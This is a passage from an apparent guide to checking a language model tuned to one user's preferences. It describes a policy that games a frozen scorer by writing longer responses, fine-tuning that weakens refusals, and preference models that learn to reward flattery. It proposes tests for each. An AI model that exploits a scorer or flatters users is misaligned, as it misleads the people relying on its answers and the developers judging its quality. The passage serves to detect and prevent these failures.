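For example, when PARED trained a policy with a frozen discriminator, the policy learned to write ever longer responses. Ruth's first round of judgements can't detect such a problem, because none of the original drafts exploit the scorer's mistakes.

Her second round should therefore compare drafts from several stages of training, along with their scores. If the score keeps rising while her win rate falls, the developer should go back to the last stage at which both were rising. If she will only use the scorer to choose among a few drafts from the original model, the developer can skip the training and check a larger pool instead, because the top-scoring draft of 64 is more likely to be one the scorer overrates than the top-scoring draft of 16.

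### Refusals and flattery

Ruth's choices can't show whether the model has become less safe. Her booking enquiries contain no dangerous requests, and she may enjoy being flattered. The developer needs to test separately how the model responds to dangerous requests and whether it flatters users.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data are harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To* (Qi et al., 2023) showed this for chat models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. In Zeng and colleagues' dialogue experiment, a reward model trained on demonstrations also became worse at safety questions. Neither result estimates the effect of training on six emails, but both are reasons to test safety after customisation. Cheng and colleagues found only a small loss of general accuracy after customisation, but an average over thousands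 of ordinary pairs can hide a large change on a few dangerous requests.

A basic check is to collect requests that the original model refuses and give them to the tuned model. If it refuses all 100 requests in a random sample, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 refusals without a failure. The developer should also include harmless requests, because many of Ruth's emails turn down bookings and the model might learn to refuse too readily.

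Flattery is harder to detect because people may choose it. Participants in the study by Röttger and colleagues said they didn't want a chatbot to make their opinions seem more extreme, yet they often preferred versions that did. Warning them about the effect made no reliable difference. They liked looking clearer and more confident, and the texts that made them look that way also tended to make their opinions seem more extreme. A preference model trained on such choices would learn to reward the exaggeration too.

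The check for flattery therefore needs questions with right answers. Ruth could tell the model that the hall seats 400 when it seats 250, and the developer could see whether the tuned model agrees more often than the original. The developer could also ask the model to assess the same email twice, once presented as Ruth's and once as a stranger's. A consistent difference would indicate flattery. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* mentions two recent benchmarks, OP-Bench and PersistBench, that test whether an assistant becomes more flattering when it remembers things about the user.

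*Personalisation within Bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a three-level framework for limiting how far a model should adapt to one person. Laws set the outer limits, the organisation that provides the model can add its own rules, and users can adapt the model only within both. Under this framework, Ruth could ask for two-sentence replies without good wishes, but the model would not be allowed to help someone forge a ticket, however much evidence it had about her taste.

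A developer has to build such limits in as conditions, because if the scores are just added, a high personal score can outweigh a low score on general standards. Suppose a false but agreeable reply scores 0.9 for Ruth's taste and 0.3 on general standards, while an honest reply scores 0.2 and 0.9. The false reply wins by 1.2 to 1.1 if the scores are added. If the developer first rejects every reply below 0.5 on general standards, only the honest one is left.
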